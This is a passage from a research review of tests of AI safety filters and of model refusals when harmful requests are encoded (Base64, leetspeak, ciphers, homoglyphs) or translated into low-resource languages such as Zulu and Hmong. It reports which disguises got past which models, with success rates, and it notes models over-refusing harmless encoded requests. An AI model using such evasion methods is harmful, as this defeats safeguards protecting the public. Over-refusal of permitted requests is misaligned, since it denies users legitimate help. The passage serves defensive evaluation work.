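GPT-5.2 flagged 93.9% of the harmful encoded prompts and none of the 100 harmless ones. It almost certainly decoded most of them, since the two groups differ mainly in meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 97.9% of the harmful prompts, but also 81% of the harmless ones. That gap of about 17 percentage points is the same as for Lakera Guard, which flagged 75% of the harmful prompts and 58% of the harmless ones.

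The difference would matter to a company whose users have ordinary reasons to send encoded text. Suppose it receives 1,000 encoded prompts, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag 98 of the harmful prompts and 729 of the harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten of its flags would be mistakes. GPT-5.2 would flag 94 harmful prompts and few or no harmless ones. (Zero mistakes out of 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%.)

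Claude Sonnet 4.6's 81% may come from the external classifier that Anthropic runs on requests, rather than from the model itself, so it doesn't establish that the model reacts to the encoding while GPT-5.2 reads the message. When the classifier blocked a prompt, Waibl and colleagues counted the block as a verdict of "harmful." This happened with 266 harmless prompts across all the jailbreak and injection tests. Leaving out the blocks cuts Claude Sonnet 4.6's average false-positive rate on jailbreaks from 14.4% to 3.5%.

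The researchers don't report how many of the blocks involved encoded prompts, so the published figures don't show how much of the 81% came from the classifier. The classifier could account for nearly all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model for which they recorded no such blocks, flagged 67.8% of the harmful encoded prompts and none of the harmless ones. If the larger model behaves similarly, its apparent failure as a general judge was caused by a filter reacting to unfamiliar text.

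General models do sometimes react to form. When the researchers put requests inside imitation data files, the median judge flagged 43.5% of the harmless requests, and GPT-5.2 flagged 48%. Some of these files also told the model to ignore its safety training, so flagging them is defensible even when the request inside is harmless.

Combining manipulations has a similar effect. In a second set of 9,069 prompts, Waibl and colleagues used software that applies one or more manipulations to a request. The median judge's false-positive rate was 2.8% with one manipulation and 23.2% with three or more. However, every harmless prompt in that set is a version of the same sentence, so the rates might be quite different for other sentences.

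GPT-5.2's result on encoded prompts supports the defense hypothesis, because the model still recognizes harm when the text is encoded. But it also means that GPT-5.2 can read at least about 94% of these harmful requests, which is what an attacker needs. Because the model outputs only a 1 or a 0 as a judge, the result doesn't show how many of them it would refuse.

### What the comparison leaves out

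The biggest gap in BELLS-O is that Waibl and colleagues ran most specialized filters only on the task they were made for. They therefore didn't test Qwen3Guard or the other leading classifiers of harmful content on the disguised prompts. On those prompts, they compared the general models only with detectors built to look for signs of an attack.

In BELLS, LLM Guard flagged almost no harmful requests even in plain English, so the results don't show that the disguises caused its misses on disguised ones. A fairer test would take a filter that catches, say, 95% of plain requests and measure how many it still catches when the same requests are encoded or translated. It might miss nearly all of them, or it might miss few in leetspeak and many in Base64. Training a small filter on disguised text could also change the result.

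The encoding category is also too broad to show how well a system detects leetspeak. It pools leetspeak with Base64, ROT13 and other codes, and each prompt uses only one of them. A system with a 50% detection rate might catch half of the prompts in every code, or all of them in some codes and none in others. Detection rates could differ widely between codes, since GPT-4 refused leetspeak requests much more often than Base64 ones in experiments by Wei and colleagues. BELLS-O has no separate category for spaced letters or diacritics. The closest is altered or split words, in which a model picked out the sensitive words and then broke them up or added stray characters.

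Waibl and colleagues also set the judges' reasoning to the lowest available level, or turned it off, because reasoning takes time and money. That setting is realistic for a filter that has to check every message, but it may make the judges worse at codes that are easier to undo step by step. GPT-5-mini flagged only 29.0% of the harmful encoded prompts, while the smaller GPT-5-nano flagged 93.6%. The researchers don't explain the difference, and the low rate doesn't show that GPT-5-mini can't read the codes at all.

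The open model gpt-oss-20b refused to judge more than a fifth of the prompts in the jailbreak and injection tests, apparently because it treated the text it was supposed to classify as a request to itself. The reported rates exclude these refusals, so they describe only the prompts that the model judged. In a real system, the operator would have to decide whether to block a prompt when the model refuses to judge it. Doing so may be sensible, but it would also block some harmless prompts.

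### How much of the bitter lesson survives

The title of the BELLS paper refers to the "bitter lesson," an idea in AI research that general methods given more computing power tend to beat methods designed for a particular task. Mariaccia and colleagues apply this idea to detecting misuse, arguing that recognizing a wide range of harmful requests and jailbreaks requires the general abilities of a large language model. If they are right, developers should build filters on strong general models, and detection should improve as those models do.

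BELLS-O supports the first part of this for disguised requests. The general models were the only systems that combined high detection with tolerably few false alarms. Across the jailbreak tests that included harmless prompts, the median false-positive rate was 14.2% for the judges and 50.4% for the detectors. The results for low-resource languages and altered words are especially good evidence because the judges did well there and flagged almost no harmless prompts.

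The results for plain requests fit the bitter lesson less well, because small specialized classifiers matched the best general models. Once a filter can read the text, extra general ability seems to add little. Ministral 3B, a small general model, also detected plain harmful requests about as well as the leaders, so generality and size need to be considered separately, though discussions of the bitter lesson tend to combine them.

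Dedicated detectors were also better at catching prompt injections. PIGuard flagged 92.1% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the best judge flagged 69.2%. This objection is weaker than it looks because the judges' instruction was to say whether a prompt was harmful, and the requests in many injections from one of the two datasets were not very harmful. A judge instructed to look for injections might have done much better.

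Newer and larger models mostly didn't catch more jailbreaks, which is the most serious problem for the bitter lesson. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models, each pair from the same family. In five pairs, the newer or larger model had fewer false positives, but in three of those five it also caught fewer harmful prompts. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged 86.4% of harmful jailbreaks and 12.5% of harmless ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 90.5% and 15.9%. The clear exception was gpt-oss-120b, which caught far more than gpt-oss-20b, though part of that difference came from leaving out the smaller model's refusals.

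The newer models may be less inclined to call prompts harmful without being worse at recognizing harm. But the defense hypothesis depends on refusals rising along with comprehension, and these comparisons give little reason to expect that to happen automatically as models improve.

### Speed and cost

General models are slow for this job. The median specialized filter was about five times as fast as the median judge on plain requests and 37 times as fast on jailbreaks. Every judge in the test would have exceeded Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds. The fastest, Ministral 3B, took 0.43 seconds per prompt, and all the others took at least half a second. Part of the difference comes from network delays, which affect models on a provider's servers but not filters that run locally. Even among systems on providers' servers, though, the specialized ones were about three times as fast on plain requests.

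Cost varies so much within each group that the choice between a filter and a general model matters less than it might seem. These are average figures from the jailbreak and injection tests, alongside detection rates for encoded requests:

| System | Type | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Harmful encoded prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | Detector | 0.03 s | $0.02 | 0.0% |
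| PIGuard | Detector | 0.21 s | $0.07 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | Judge | 1.81 s | $0.06 | 93.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 2.46 s | $0.14 | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 1.25 s | $1.05 | 93.9% |

PIGuard's 79.5% is much less impressive than it looks, because it also flagged 79% of the harmless encoded prompts. GPT-5-nano flagged only 2.3% of those, and it cost slightly less than PIGuard and about a seventeenth as much as GPT-5.2. A judge that reads encoded text is therefore affordable for a company that can wait two seconds for an answer, but the choice is harder for a company that needs one almost immediately.

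An earlier abstract by Waibl and colleagues, which covered 28 systems, described specialized filters as 5 to 10 times faster and about 10 times cheaper than frontier models on plain requests. The revised version still reports that filters are about five times faster, but it attributes cost mainly to how a company runs the system. For example, Qwen3Guard's cost per 1,000 plain requests fell from 13 cents to about 0.4 cents when it processed them in batches of up to 512 on a cheaper graphics card. A company needs a lot of traffic to fill such batches, and each prompt must wait for the rest of its batch.

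CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)* describes a live leaderboard that gives equal weight to detection, false positives, speed and cost. Half of a system's rank therefore doesn't depend on how well it judges prompts, and a fast, cheap detector can move up the ranking even if it misses most encoded requests. Users can change the weights, and those mainly worried about disguised requests should do so. They should also repeat their own tests periodically, because a system can change while its name stays the same. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 percentage points for reasons that Waibl and colleagues couldn't identify.

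## Tests of what models answer when English requests are disguised

A model acting as a generalist judge only has to give a verdict on a prompt, but when a user sends it the same prompt, it has to decide whether to help. Researchers have been recording those decisions since 2023, and their conclusions depend a lot on how they score nonsensical replies.

### CipherChat and GPT-4

The best-known early test is CipherChat, from *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (2023), by Yuan, Jiao and colleagues. They sent encoded harmful prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and had the models reply in the same code. The prompts covered 11 safety domains, such as crime, insults, privacy and mental health, with 199 in each, in both Chinese and English. GPT-4 graded the replies for harm, and on crime it agreed with human graders 96.3% of the time.

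For the crime prompts, people also read 50 replies per code and marked whether each was a natural, relevant response. These are the English results. "ASCII" here means writing each character as its standard number, so "tomato" becomes 116 111 109 97 116 111. The Caesar cipher moves each letter three places along the alphabet, and Atbash reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z.

| Code | GPT-3.5 Turbo: sensible replies | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmful replies | GPT-4: sensible replies | GPT-4: harmful replies |
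|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Caesar | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| Morse | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Atbash | 0% | – | 24% | – |

Across all 11 domains, English prompts in ASCII got harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo 23.7% of the time and from GPT-4 72.1%. In a few domains, including insults and mental health, GPT-4's rate was close to 100%. These rates include toxic replies, such as ones about someone's mental health, as well as dangerous instructions. Yuan and colleagues called GPT-4 "too smart to be safe" because it understood the codes better and followed instructions in them more faithfully, while its refusal training, mostly in ordinary language, didn't carry over to them. Wei and colleagues described this problem in the same year as mismatched generalization.

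The title is a little unfair to GPT-4. In ASCII, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave sensible replies to only 48% of the crime prompts and harmful replies to 37.2%, so about 78% of its sensible replies were harmful, compared with 68% for GPT-4. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to a slightly smaller share of the prompts it could read, but it could read twice as many. To give harmful replies no more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, it would have had to refuse about 63% of the prompts instead of 32%. These figures are rough because the two rates come from samples of different sizes.

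GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo on Chinese crime prompts written as Unicode numbers. It gave more sensible replies (98% against 72%) but fewer harmful ones (10.7% against 26.6%), as the defense hypothesis predicts. But averaged over all 11 domains in the same code, GPT-4 gave more harmful replies (45.2% against 17.4%).

The harmful replies also depended partly on the sample exchanges in the prompts, which contained harmful answers. When Yuan and colleagues replaced those with harmless samples, GPT-4's rate of harmful replies to English crime prompts fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII, from 73.4% to 25.6% in Caesar and from 55.3% to 39.7% in Morse. A version of the attack with no encoding produced a rate of 70.9%, about as high as with the best ciphers. So for ASCII at least, the high rate reflects the rest of the prompt more than the encoding.

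In a smaller test, Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts, and none of them was harmful, so a model that can read a code won't necessarily give harmful answers in it. The versions of Llama 2 and Falcon in the same test gave few or no harmful replies because they could hardly reply in ASCII at all, which is much less reassuring.

### When nonsense counts as a refusal

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) found a similar pattern across more models. Its 440 requests range from serious crimes to legal advice that a model may not be qualified to give, so even cautious models answer some of them in plain English. It also tested eight models on the requests in four codes. GPT-4o answered 30% of the plain requests, 42% of those in ASCII and 46% in Caesar, but only 10% in Morse and none in Atbash.

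The other seven models answered almost nothing in any of the codes. Mistral 7B, for example, answered 67% of the plain requests but only between 0 and 2% of the encoded ones. It mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, and *SORRY-Bench* counts every reply without real help, including nonsense, as a refusal, so the drop doesn't show that the model became more responsible.

That is a reasonable way to measure how much harm a model does today, but it poorly predicts what the next model will do, since that model may be able to read the encoded requests.

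### Four outcomes for five small models

In October 2026, Maddula published a test designed to distinguish refusal from confusion. A language model wrote 300 harmful requests for the test in six categories, including cybercrime, harassment and dangerous materials. Simple programs turned each request into six disguised versions, making 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered each prompt once, giving 10,500 replies.

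A simple rule picked out the short refusals, and a large language model then sorted the rest, which were most of the replies, into Maddula's four outcomes. The table combines the results for all five models, except in the last column, which leaves out Mistral 7B and is calculated from each model's rates.

| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Harmful compliance without Mistral 7B |
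|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 5.83% |
| Emoji | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0.92% |
| Homoglyphs | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 6.42% |
| Leetspeak and emoji | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.92% |
| Leetspeak, homoglyphs and emoji | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.00% |
| Base64 | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 0.17% |

The share of replies in which a model understood the request and gave no help fell from 76.87% in plain text to 60.40% in leetspeak and 32.93% in Base64. If replies were scored only on whether they gave harmful help, the share counted as safe would instead rise from 77% in plain text to almost 98% in leetspeak and almost 100% in Base64.

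Each disguised prompt was made from a plain one, so Maddula could also trace the 343 cases in which a model had given harmful help with the plain version. In leetspeak, 242 of them became comprehension failures, 67 became safe responses, 26 stayed harmful, and 8 produced replies too garbled to judge. In Base64, 299 became comprehension failures, 34 became safe responses, and none stayed harmful.

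When requests were encoded in Base64, models often reported decoding the message but then gave an unrelated answer. Mistral 7B answered a request for help attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce, and Gemma 3 4B answered a request about chemical manufacturing with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

### How much of this is Mistral 7B

Mistral 7B gave harmful help with 91% of the plain requests, while none of the other four models did so with more than 12%. It accounts for 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful replies in the whole study, and 273 of the 343 in the trace. It also failed to understand 84% of the leetspeak prompts. At least 226 of the 242 replies that turned from harmful help into confusion must therefore be Mistral 7B's. (It had 253 comprehension failures in leetspeak, and only 27 of those could have come from requests that it hadn't answered harmfully in plain text.)

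The trace therefore mainly reflects one model that has weak refusal training and also reads leetspeak badly. The other four models had given harmful help 70 times in plain text. By the same arithmetic, at least 35 of those became safe responses in leetspeak and at most 16 became comprehension failures. For these four models, confusion is mostly not the reason leetspeak looks safe.

The pooled emoji results also combine opposite changes. Harmful compliance fell only slightly overall, from 22.87% to 20.27%, but Mistral 7B's rate rose to 98.67% while the rate for the other four models together fell from 5.83% to 0.67%, almost entirely because they gave more safe responses. The emoji prompts also rephrase the request as a question, so this drop doesn't establish that the four models treat odd formatting as a warning sign. In *SORRY-Bench*, six of eight models answered slightly fewer requests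 when these were phrased as questions, so the phrasing may explain part of the drop.

Gemma 2 9B did much better than the other models on encoded text. It gave safe responses to 83% of the 300 Base64 prompts, failed to understand 16%, and gave harmful help with two prompts. Gemma 3 4B, a newer but smaller model, failed to understand 96%. On leetspeak, Gemma 2 9B failed to understand only 3% and gave harmful help with 2.3%, compared with 12% in plain text. Gemma 2 9B therefore understood the most encoded prompts and also gave the most safe responses, without an external filter.

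However, Maddula counts a short refusal such as "I can't help with that" as a safe response, even though it doesn't show that the model decoded the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B also appears to have given safe responses to about 73% of the Base64 prompts, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that model and found that it couldn't decode Base64. It was probably refusing because the prompts looked suspicious. Gemma 2 9B may have been doing the same, and Maddula can't rule this out because the study includes no harmless Base64 prompts.

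Comprehension failures may also be overcounted. A person checked 29 of them on leetspeak, Base64 and mixed prompts, and agreed with 19. Of the other ten, six looked like safe responses and two like harmful compliance. The models were also compressed copies, which may read unusual text worse than the originals. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to overturn the main result because the gap between 65.60% and 0.27% is so large.

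The biggest limitation on what the study can show about disguises is that its models are small. Attackers care about capable models, and Maddula tested none of the leading ones. The largest model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is reported separately because part of its run used different settings and produced 490 empty replies, including every reply to the Base64 prompts. Its leetspeak results are complete. It responded safely to 94% of the prompts, misunderstood 4% and gave harmful help with 1.67%, compared with 1% in plain text. So this model could read leetspeak and still refused nearly all the requests.

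### What happens to harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues supply the harmless controls that most of these tests lack. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, wrote them with homoglyphs, and placed them in a prompt that told the model the text was encoded. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters refused at these rates:

| Model | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | Disguised harmful | Disguised harmless |
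|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Of the four models, only Qwen2.5 7B still distinguished disguised harmful requests from harmless ones reasonably well. All four refused the harmful requests at nearly equal rates. Llama 3.1 8B refused them most often, but it refused the harmless requests just as often. Its refusals no longer depended on what the text asked for, even though it could decode the text.

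The disguise itself caused little of the change in Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. The model still refused 83% of the harmless requests when Zhang and colleagues told it that a request was encoded but left the request in ordinary letters. Qwen2.5 7B refused only 12% in the same test, and its false alarms came from the altered characters.

This may also explain why Mistral 7B gave harmful help with 59% of the homoglyph prompts in Maddula's study but refused 91% of the harmful ones here. Maddula's prompts contained the altered letters without comment, while these announced an encoding. For Mistral 7B, the announcement alone raised refusals of harmful requests from 37% to 60%. The two sets of requests also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that anyone quoting a model's compliance rate for "homoglyphs" should say what else was in the prompt.

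A second disguise, Unicode's bold mathematical letters, gave quite different results. Three of the four models could read text in these letters perfectly. Tülu 3 8B refused 95% of the plain harmful requests but only 44% of those in bold letters, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 59%. Qwen2.5 7B dropped only to 86%. This is probably the clearest evidence for the exposure hypothesis among small models, because they understood the text fully and still refused less often. It isn't conclusive, since a reply that doesn't refuse may still contain no useful help. Zhang and colleagues chose not to report harmful compliance because their automatic grader flagged 61 to 70% of the replies to plain, harmless prompts as successful attacks.

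### Larger models and reasoning models

Results for frontier models are harder to summarize because researchers test different versions with different attacks. Researchers can test reading separately from answering by asking the model only to decode the text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, gave five models harmless and harmful text in several ciphers and measured how often they recovered it exactly.

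Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless texts in Caesar cipher but only 64% of the harmful requests. For Morse code, the figures were 95% and 61%. Since the encoding is equally hard in both cases, refusals presumably account for most of the gap. GPT-4o, by contrast, decoded 86% of both the harmless and the harmful Morse texts. Refusing to decode isn't obviously better, because a moderator might have a good reason to ask what an encoded message means.

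The rate of exact decoding can also mislead, because small mistakes can look like the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate in Atbash fell from 90% to 58%, but a measure that gives credit for nearly correct text fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, so the model was mostly making small mistakes.

GPT-4o's ability to decode Morse also makes its results in *SORRY-Bench* harder to interpret. It answered only 10% of the Morse requests there, but if it could read them, it may have refused many, and confusion wouldn't fully explain the low rate. However, Maskey and colleagues showed the models a worked example of each cipher, which makes decoding easier, so GPT-4o may have struggled more in *SORRY-Bench* without one.

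Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, should be good at decoding disguised requests, but those steps also give them a chance to recognize that a decoded request is harmful. *MetaCipher* (2025) tried 21 ciphers on 12 models and found that every reasoning model except DeepSeek's complied much less often than the ordinary models. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, 45% of the harmful prompts succeeded when disguised with at least one of the 21 ciphers.

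The combined 45% success rate doesn't mean that any single cipher works often. If the 21 ciphers succeeded independently of one another, a success rate of about 3% each would produce it. Their successes overlap, so the true average is probably higher. But an attacker can try all 21, so the combined figure is more relevant to a developer who doesn't block repeated attempts.

DeepSeek's reasoning model stands out again in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), a test of requests for malicious software. DeepSeek-R1 refused 54% of the plain requests and 44% of those sent with the CipherChat method. Refusals rose from 76% to 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 70% to 73% for one of DeepSeek's older coding models, though the older model may have understood less. Being able to reason through a cipher evidently wasn't enough to make R1 refuse.

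In *SORRY-Bench*, persuasive wording in plain English raised GPT-4o's compliance from 30% to between 82 and 95%, far more than any cipher did. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B answered 1.9% of a set of requests at least once in eight tries when the wording was blunt, and 52.6% when it was indirect. Two automatic graders agreed that most of the answers it gave only to the indirect versions were harmful. None of these prompts needed decoding. Refusals can fail even when the model understands the request, so better decoding alone is unlikely to make them reliable.

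### Does compliance rise and then fall?

If refusals eventually catch up with comprehension, compliance with a given disguise should rise and then fall as models improve.

The evidence for the rise is good. GPT-4 was less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo in almost every comparison in CipherChat. Of the eight models in *SORRY-Bench*, only GPT-4o answered more requests in any code than in plain text. Schwarz (2025) tested four models in *Unvalidated Trust* and found that better decoding sometimes went with more compliance.

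The fall is much less certain. Claude 2, gpt-oss-20b and most of the reasoning models in *MetaCipher* can read disguised requests and usually refuse them, but they come from different developers, whose refusal training differs as much as their models' ability does. GPT-4 complied with most of the ASCII prompts that Claude 2 refused, even though Claude 2 was no more capable, so capability can't explain that difference. A proper test would give the same disguised prompts and harmless controls to models that differ in ability but had the same refusal training, and would measure comprehension, refusal and harmful help.

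Models are still getting better at understanding disguised requests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks, most of them ciphers, affected Claude models' accuracy on science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at length, lost only 7.7%. Failure to understand disguised requests therefore protects the newest models much less than it protected GPT-3.5 Turbo.

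The level of capability at which models are most vulnerable may also differ for each disguise. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) concludes that reasoning helps models resist simple attacks but makes them more vulnerable to stacked ciphers. A model that has learned to refuse requests in an easy code can then be most vulnerable to a harder one that it has only just become able to read. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), cipher attacks still worked on frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

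Leetspeak seems less effective than it once was against models with decent refusal training. GPT-4 already refused most harmful requests in leetspeak in 2023, and gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 2 9B each answered only about 2% of them in Maddula's study. Researchers have studied spaced letters and diacritics far less than ciphers. The closest evidence comes from *SORRY-Bench*, where misspellings changed compliance by at most 5 percentage points for six of the eight models and by at most 12 for the other two. Spaced letters and diacritics keep most of the original letters, so refusal training probably carries over to them better than to Base64, but this is a guess until someone tests it on current models, with harmless text in the same form for comparison.

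## Tests of what models answer in low-resource languages

Translation is a useful comparison with leetspeak and ciphers because it produces ordinary writing. A Swahili speaker might say "Mwagilia nyanya maji usiku wa leo" to tell someone to water the tomatoes tonight. A model learns both Swahili and English from text that people wrote, but it has far less Swahili to learn from, and developers have concentrated refusal training on English. Comprehension and refusal should therefore both weaken as training text gets scarcer, and researchers can measure which weakens faster. The answer also matters to ordinary users, because people who write in Zulu usually aren't disguising anything.

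### GPT-4 in Zulu, Hmong and Guarani

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and labeled each one by hand as harmful, a refusal, or unclear. A reply counted as harmful if it encouraged the user's goal or gave at least one usable step toward it. These are some of the results, with a last column calculated from the others:

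| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |

The paper is best known for a 79% attack success rate in low-resource languages. This combined rate counts an attack as successful if GPT-4 gives a harmful reply in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The average for a single language was 35%. The combined rate was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource languages. Translation costs almost nothing, so an attacker could easily try all four low-resource languages.

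GPT-4 gave far fewer harmful replies in Hmong than in Zulu, largely because it often failed to understand Hmong. It gave a clear reply to only a third of the Hmong prompts, and most of those replies were harmful. With the other prompts, it often identified the language, translated the prompt into English, or misread it, for example by taking a computer "script" for a theater script. If GPT-4 had understood Hmong as well as Zulu and refused no more often, about 60% of its replies would have been harmful instead of 29%. Yong and colleagues also counted "I don't understand this language" as a refusal, so the refusal rates are probably a little too high.

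Some of the harmful replies were only mildly harmful. One example in the paper is a reply in Zulu explaining that a VPN lets people get around government censorship. Yong and colleagues also found that replies to a popular English jailbreak were more detailed than the translated ones, probably because GPT-4 wrote better in English.

The same test included prompts encoded in Base64, and GPT-4 answered only one of the 520, compared with about a third in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against Base64 in the meantime, but if so, it didn't extend to Zulu.

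### MultiJail and its threefold gap

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine other languages. They sent the prompts in this benchmark, MultiJail, to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and to the same version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues tested. GPT-4 also graded the replies as unsafe, safe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). In a smaller preliminary test, its grades had agreed closely with human grades.

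ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 4.3% of the prompts in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones. GPT-4's rates were 3.6% and 10.2%. These rates are the source of the common claim that low-resource languages are about three times as dangerous as high-resource ones. In English, both models' rates were below 1%.

The threefold gap is much smaller than the one Yong and colleagues found, mainly because the two teams classified languages differently. Deng and colleagues count Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the middle group. The studies mostly agree on the languages they share. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 13.3% in one and 12.7% in the other, and the rates in the other four shared languages differ by at most about 5 percentage points. Low-resource languages vary so much that a figure for the whole group depends heavily on which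 ones it includes.

The Bengali results are also a small test of whether better comprehension makes a model more dangerous. Invalid replies fell from 8.3% for ChatGPT to 4.1% for GPT-4, so GPT-4 apparently understood more, but unsafe replies also fell, from 28.3% to 12.7%. In Javanese, GPT-4 had slightly higher rates of both invalid and unsafe replies than ChatGPT.

Deng and colleagues then put a well-known English jailbreak instruction in front of each prompt. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to an average of 80.9% across the nine languages and barely depended on how much training text a language had. When the researchers also translated the jailbreak instruction, the rate fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect ChatGPT no longer fully understood the instruction. Failing to understand can therefore protect a model from a manipulative prompt as well as from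 a harmful request.

### What has changed since 2023

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They started with 47 MultiJail prompts that Google Translate handled well. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to 17.4% of prompts in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The other six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2) stayed at or below 10% in every language.

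The paper concludes that translation alone has become mostly ineffective as a jailbreak, but its main comparison with the past is mistaken. It compares its Swahili results with the 83.5% rate of unsafe answers that Deng and colleagues measured for ChatGPT in 2023, when they had also attached a jailbreak instruction. Without that instruction, the rate in Swahili was 7.9% for ChatGPT and 6.3% for GPT-4. These rates were already low, so the new Swahili results show no clear improvement.

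Newer models probably do give fewer harmful replies in Zulu. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 53% of Yong and colleagues' prompts in that language, and the rates for all seven newer models were far lower. The newer models were tested on different prompts, but the two sets had produced similar rates for GPT-4 in the languages they shared, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain such a large drop. There are no comparable earlier figures for Afrikaans or Xhosa.

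Jailbreaks spread over longer conversations still worked. Marx and Dunaiski translated 55 conversations in which people had already jailbroken a model step by step. The average harmful rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The models were safer in the low-resource languages than in English, partly because they gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in Zulu and Xhosa. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about the same share of the web pages that developers commonly train on, so the amount of training text doesn't fully explain the differences.

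When native speakers corrected the translations and carried on the conversations themselves, the rates rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in Xhosa and Zulu. The rate in English also rose, by 15 points, although there was no translation to correct. Marx and Dunaiski take the increases in Xhosa and Zulu as confirmation that poor translation had made the attacks less effective. That may be true, but the human testers could also adapt to each reply, and they used only three of the seven models, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of translation.

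In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, refusal of harmful prompts falls from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the four languages tested, which include Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports large differences between open models, with average attack success rates in low-resource languages ranging from 1.2% to 37.2%.

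Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the safety gap persists. Some of their main evidence is from the 2023 tests of GPT-4, so the review is weaker evidence about current models than its date suggests. They also compare the 79% for low-resource languages with rates below 15% for high-resource languages, without mentioning that the 79% combines four languages while the lower rates are for single languages. The fair comparisons between low-resource and high-resource languages are 79% with 11% for combined attacks, or at most 53% with at most 7% for single languages.

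The review's criticism of translated benchmarks is stronger, because a translated English prompt can't test for dangers that arise locally. One study in the review found that gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The review also found few safety benchmarks for African languages.

Developers' own tests can omit low-resource languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports refusal tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the model gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On Anthropic's website, which supplies such instructions, it gave harmless responses to 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.3% of harmless ones. These rates pool all seven languages, so they could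 hide a weak result in one of them. For example, six languages at 97% and one at 81% would average about 94.7%. Such a large difference is unlikely among widely written languages, but the tests don't measure how the model behaves in Yoruba or Khmer.

### Unsafe answers and useless ones

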